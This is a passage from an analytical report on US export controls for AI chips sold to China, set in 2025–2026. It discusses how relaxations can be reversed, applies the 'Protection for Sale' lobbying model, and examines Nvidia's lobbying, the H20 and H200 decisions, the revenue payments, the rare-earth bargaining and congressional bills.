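The exporter can still withhold new chips, spare parts, repairs and software updates. Withholding new chips matters most. Suppose a buyer has 100,000 chips and 5 per cent of the remaining ones fail each year, without repair or replacement. After five years about 77,000 still work. If chip speed keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, new chips are by then about ten times as fast as the buyer's, so obsolescence puts the buyer at a far greater disadvantage than breakdowns do. Withholding software updates has an uncertain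 effect, because old versions keep running and the buyer's engineers can write some updates themselves.

A government that expects to reverse a relaxation should prefer licensed rental of chips to shipment if it trusts the operator, because the operator can end a rental within minutes.

Reversing a relaxation also makes smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI argues that the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 had this effect. A government that ends a relaxation should increase inspections at the same time.

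Officials can make a relaxation easier to reverse by setting an end date at the start. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by companies on the list. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. An end date like this brings the restriction back unless officials act, whereas a relaxation with only a review date continues by default. An end date suits sales to a rival. A review date with published triggers is better for a partner building a data centre, which needs longer terms.

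The triggers should be events that both sides can verify. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of a buyer's chips | Stop new shipments to that buyer until it explains the gap |
| A buyer's monthly report is 30 days late | Require individual licences again |
| A buyer gets a new controlling owner | Screen it again before the next shipment |
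| The rival's own chip output doubles | Review whether the technical limit still makes sense |

A reversal also needs a transition period. The November 2026 rule gave some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive and existing data-centre services 90 days to obtain licences. When BIS withdrew the Korean chipmakers' standing permission in 2025, it gave them 120 days. Long notice helps companies that relied on the old rules, but it gives buyers time to stockpile. The exporting country can prevent stockpiling by barring new orders at once and using the transition period only for existing services and repairs.

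## Explaining a relaxation: security, sales, revenue or bargaining

How long a relaxation lasts depends partly on why the government granted it. If the government lifted a restriction because a rival already makes an equivalent product, future officials have little reason to restore it. If the government traded the restriction away in a deal, it may reimpose it when the other side breaks the deal. Officials usually cite national security or competitiveness whatever their reasons, so an analyst has to look at their actions as well as their statements.

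### Five explanations and what to expect from each

A government may lift a restriction for any of five reasons. Each should leave different evidence in when the decision is made, what it covers and who benefits.

| Explanation | Timing | Scope | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item matters less for security | After a new technical or military assessment | All products of similar capability | Exporters and buyers in general |
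| Rivals already supply it | After a foreign equivalent goes on sale in quantity | Only products with a real foreign equivalent | Exporters that were losing sales |
| Exporting companies pressed for it | After lobbying or meetings with officials | Limits that fit particular companies' products | Those companies |
| The government wanted revenue | When officials agree on a payment | Products that sell well, with few limits on quantity | The treasury |
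| The government traded it for something else | During or soon after negotiations | Whatever the other government wanted | The other government, and whoever needed its concession |

The timing of a decision is the weakest of these tests for AI chips. Nvidia was lobbying and the US was negotiating with China for much of 2025, so almost any decision that year would have followed both. The scope of a decision is more informative, because officials have to write the limits into a rule. A list of beneficiaries shows who had a motive, but a company can profit from a decision it did nothing to bring about.

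### The administration's case

The administration's supporters can make a serious security argument for the China sales. The sales kept Chinese developers on American software, helped pay for research and gave away none of Nvidia's newest technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC that export restrictions had spurred Chinese innovation, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. If he is right, the United States would eventually lose its lead under a total ban. In November 2026, Trump called selling chips below the most advanced level "a good thing, not a bad thing", in remarks quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

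The best evidence that security mattered is Trump's refusal to let Nvidia sell its faster Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia wanted those sales, and a percentage charge on them would have raised more money for the government, so neither lobbying nor revenue explains the refusal.

But this shows only that officials thought Blackwell too dangerous to sell, not that they had found the H200 safe. BIS published no analysis of what Chinese users could do with the H200. The claim that China could already supply itself is even weaker, because Huawei can make so few chips.

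### "Protection for Sale"

Economists have a standard model of how companies influence trade policy. In Grossman and Helpman (1992), *Protection For Sale*, organised industries offer politicians contributions that depend on the policy they choose. The politicians care about both the contributions and the welfare of voters, and pick the policy that gives them the best combination. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, a test of the model with the same main title, write the government's aim as

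G = βW + (1 − β)C

where W is the public's economic welfare, C is total contributions, and β is the weight on welfare, between 0 and 1. The resulting tariff t on an industry's product satisfies

t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (β / (1 − β) + α) × z / e

Here I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if not, α is the share of the population represented by a lobby, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports fall when their price rises. An industry with a larger output gains more from a higher price, so it offers more for protection. When e is high, a tariff causes a larger economic loss, so politicians are less willing to grant one.

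In an invented example, an industry has a lobby, lobbies represent half the population, and z / e is 2. The tariff is then about 12 per cent if β is 0.9 and about 2 per cent if β is 0.98.

Goldberg and Maggi used 1983 data on US non-tariff trade barriers to estimate β at about 0.98, which means politicians give a dollar of public welfare 49 times the weight of a dollar in contributions. Lobbying still helped to explain which industries got protection, and they ruled out a government that cared only about welfare.

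The model also covers exports, where t is a subsidy, so an industry with a lobby gets help selling abroad. An export ban blocks sales abroad, and the model implies that an organised exporter such as Nvidia will pay to have it lifted.

Other parts of the model fit chip exports poorly. Its measure of welfare leaves out military risk, which is the main drawback of selling chips to a rival. It assumes that world prices are fixed, but Nvidia can set its own. It includes no foreign government that might refuse the goods, as Beijing did, and it treats the exporter's government as a single decision-maker.

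Adding the security risk changes what lobbying can achieve. Suppose officials relax a control when

β × (economic gain − security harm) + (1 − β) × C > 0

Neither paper contains this adaptation. If the gain is $5 billion, officials put the harm at $6 billion and β is 0.98, a company would have to contribute more than $49 billion to change the decision. If the company persuades officials that the harm is only $4 billion, it would not have to contribute anything.

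Persuasion seems to work in trade policy. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2011) studied bills to suspend American tariffs between 1999 and 2006 and found that opposition from competing companies had a significant effect even when those companies spent nothing on lobbying. Spending records may therefore miss much of a company's influence, especially if its chief executive can speak directly to the president.

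### Nvidia's access to officials

Huang built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the H200 decision, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The relationship survived Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors to do so.

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* links the H20 reversal to Huang's lobbying at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. But Huang dined there in early April 2025, days before the government began to require a licence for the chip, so any effect the dinner had on the reversal took more than three months.

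Nvidia won a clearer victory in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. That figure comes from an opponent of the company, but it is very small compared with the Chinese market, which Huang values at about $100 billion a year.

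Nvidia also gave $25 million towards a new White House ballroom, just over a month before Trump approved the H200 sales. Huang told Congress that the White House had asked for a donation without naming a sum, and he denied any link with the chips. Minval Politika, a news site relaying a Wall Street Journal report, found no evidence in the testimony that the approval depended on the gift. The timing justifies an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove that the donation influenced the approval.

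House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The New York Times also reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Both matters concern how officials enforced the controls, so they are only indirect evidence about why Trump relaxed them.

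### The 15 and 25 per cent payments

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, including the H20. Days later the White House was still working out whether this was legal, Tom's Hardware reported. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act bans fees in connection with licence applications. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) cited both prohibitions.

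Trump personally negotiated the H200 payment with Huang. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, quotes Huang's testimony that Trump opened at 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25. The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, reports that Representative Gregory Meeks said Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had seen no legal basis for handing over a share of sales. The administration then made the payment an import tariff, which Nvidia pays when it brings the chips to the United States for testing. The tariff on a chip valued at $30,000 is $7,500.

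Importers can often get a refund of duty, called drawback, on goods they re-export. The proclamation rules out drawback, as the accounting firm EY explains in *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

The tariff's scope fits a charge on sales to China much better than it fits the official purpose, which is to protect national security by encouraging domestic production. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) objects to the United States' dependence on foreign chips, but the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research and consumer products, which are the imports that create this dependence. Global Trade Alert adds that no American factory can make the H200 or the MI325X, so the tariff has no domestic producer to protect.

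Whether the tariff is lawful is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the arguments. In the administration's favour, customs collects the money on import, the tariff might apply to some chips that stay in the country, and a chip made in America for China would escape it. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs of this kind. Against this, the chips enter the country only because BIS requires the tests, so the tariff may in effect be a tax on exports. The government could charge for services such as inspection, but the fee should reflect the cost of the service, not the value of the chips.

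Lawfare published an article that unequivocally called the payments illegal, but the courts may never rule on the question. Nvidia has the most obvious grounds to sue, but if it won, the government could refuse its licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

The tariff has raised little so far. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its best quarter would have brought in at most $600 million, or about 45 minutes of federal spending.

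Trump's motive depends on what he expected in December 2025. TechInsights estimated Chinese demand at $40–50 billion, on which a 25 per cent tariff would have raised $10–12.5 billion, and Trump might well have found that attractive. But "Protection for Sale" treats such a payment as public revenue, not as a contribution to politicians, so the tariff is not evidence that Nvidia bought the decision in that sense.

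The Tax Policy Center warned that such charges invite corruption, because a government that picks which companies and products pay can also sell exemptions. The charges also give the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

### Rare earths and the truce with China

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of them. Magnet shortages soon threatened Western carmakers. American and Chinese officials held talks in May and June, and in July the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume. Lutnick told CNBC that month that officials had made the chip part of their trade deal on magnets.

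That October China announced much wider restrictions, which also covered some foreign products containing its rare earths. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce. China suspended the October restrictions for a year. The United States suspended its new rule on companies owned by those on the Entity List. Liberal.gr, a Greek news site, also describes this postponement as part of the negotiations over rare earths.

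This exchange was even in one respect, because each side could restore its restriction after a year. The H20 deal was less even, because China can stop issuing magnet licences at any time, while the United States cannot recall chips it has sold.

Even so, trading chips for magnets can be a reasonable security decision, because American weapons makers need the magnets and an old chip may be a small concession. Judging the trade would require knowing how many magnets China released in return and whether it would have released them anyway.

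Diplomacy with China remained important in 2026. On 16 November Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Asked why Lutnick had been slow to act against Megaspeed, Trump said acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". Yet BIS released its rule on remote access the day he left rather than a week later, so the administration was not putting the truce above everything else.

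### A divided government

The American government had several reasons for what it did in 2026, whereas these explanations assume that a government has only one. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, relaying CNN) reports that the Commerce Department resisted the November rule for some time, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for it. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) describes a tug-of-war between Commerce, which promotes overseas sales, and departments that want a tougher line on China.

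The order of events matters for predicting policy. Commerce lost control of the rule just after the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed had weakened both Lutnick and Nvidia. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years, so the change in November was in which officials could get their way, not a sudden increase in the danger.

Republicans in Congress were divided too. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, while David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed criticism that it would limit Trump's authority. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the original version gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences. Congress could block them by enacting a joint resolution, but this was a weak check because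 the president can veto one.

By 5 December 2026, the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one or published the final text.

| Bill | Main effect, as reported in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restricts remote access |
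| Chip Security Act | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Starts talks with allies on chipmaking equipment, then applies American controls to foreign companies |

The AI Overwatch Act would codify Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell chips to China. As reported, it may leave the H200 policy unchanged. If it passes, a future president who wanted to trade Blackwell chips for a Chinese concession would need Congress's consent until the ban expired.

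### Testing the explanations on three decisions

The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. A new security assessment or new foreign supply explains the reversal poorly, because the chip was the same and Chinese factories cannot have transformed their output in three months. Revenue came too late to explain it, because Nvidia agreed to the 15 per cent payment only in August, though the payment may have been a condition of the actual licences. Bargaining fits best, since the talks on magnets fell between the two decisions and Lutnick confirmed the link. Company pressure probably helped, because Nvidia gave officials a ready argument for offering this particular concession.

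Bargaining explains the H200 sales less well. Trump approved them about five weeks after the truce and said that Xi had "responded positively", but the announcement named no Chinese concession. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had bargained for them. Company pressure better explains the scope of the relaxation, since BIS set its technical limits just above the two chips that Trump had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell. The haggling shows that Trump also cared about revenue, but a government mainly after money would probably not have capped the quantity or left three-quarters of the requested chips unapproved. Those limits suggest that officials concerned about security or American supply shaped the terms after Trump had made the main decision.

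The July 2026 rule for the UAE is much easier to explain, because BIS openly justified it by the country's military help against Iran and investment in the United States. The administration had favoured this kind of exchange since May 2025, when it dropped the worldwide tiers and planned to negotiate access country by country, according to Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The rule's scope also fits a bargain between governments, since it eased exports of military goods and satellites, which a chip company had no reason to request, and included no charge on sales. Company pressure could explain the exemption for eight named American technology companies, but a wish to keep the chips under American supervision would explain it equally well.

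### What the public record cannot settle

The most important conversations took place in private between Trump and Huang. According to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, Huang told Congress that he regularly deleted Trump's messages, but promised to keep them in future. The committees counted 260 times in the same interview when he answered "I don't know" or "I do not recall", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). His testimony shows how the two men settled on 25 per cent, but not why Trump was willing to allow sales of the H200 at all.

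Some documents would narrow the uncertainty. Commerce's drafts of the technical limits would show whether anyone tested alternatives to 21,000 TPP, its revenue forecasts how much money officials expected, and notes from the trade talks whether China ever asked for the H200. Some of these may become public, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia. Even the full set might not show whether Trump would have approved the sales if Nvidia had refused to pay.
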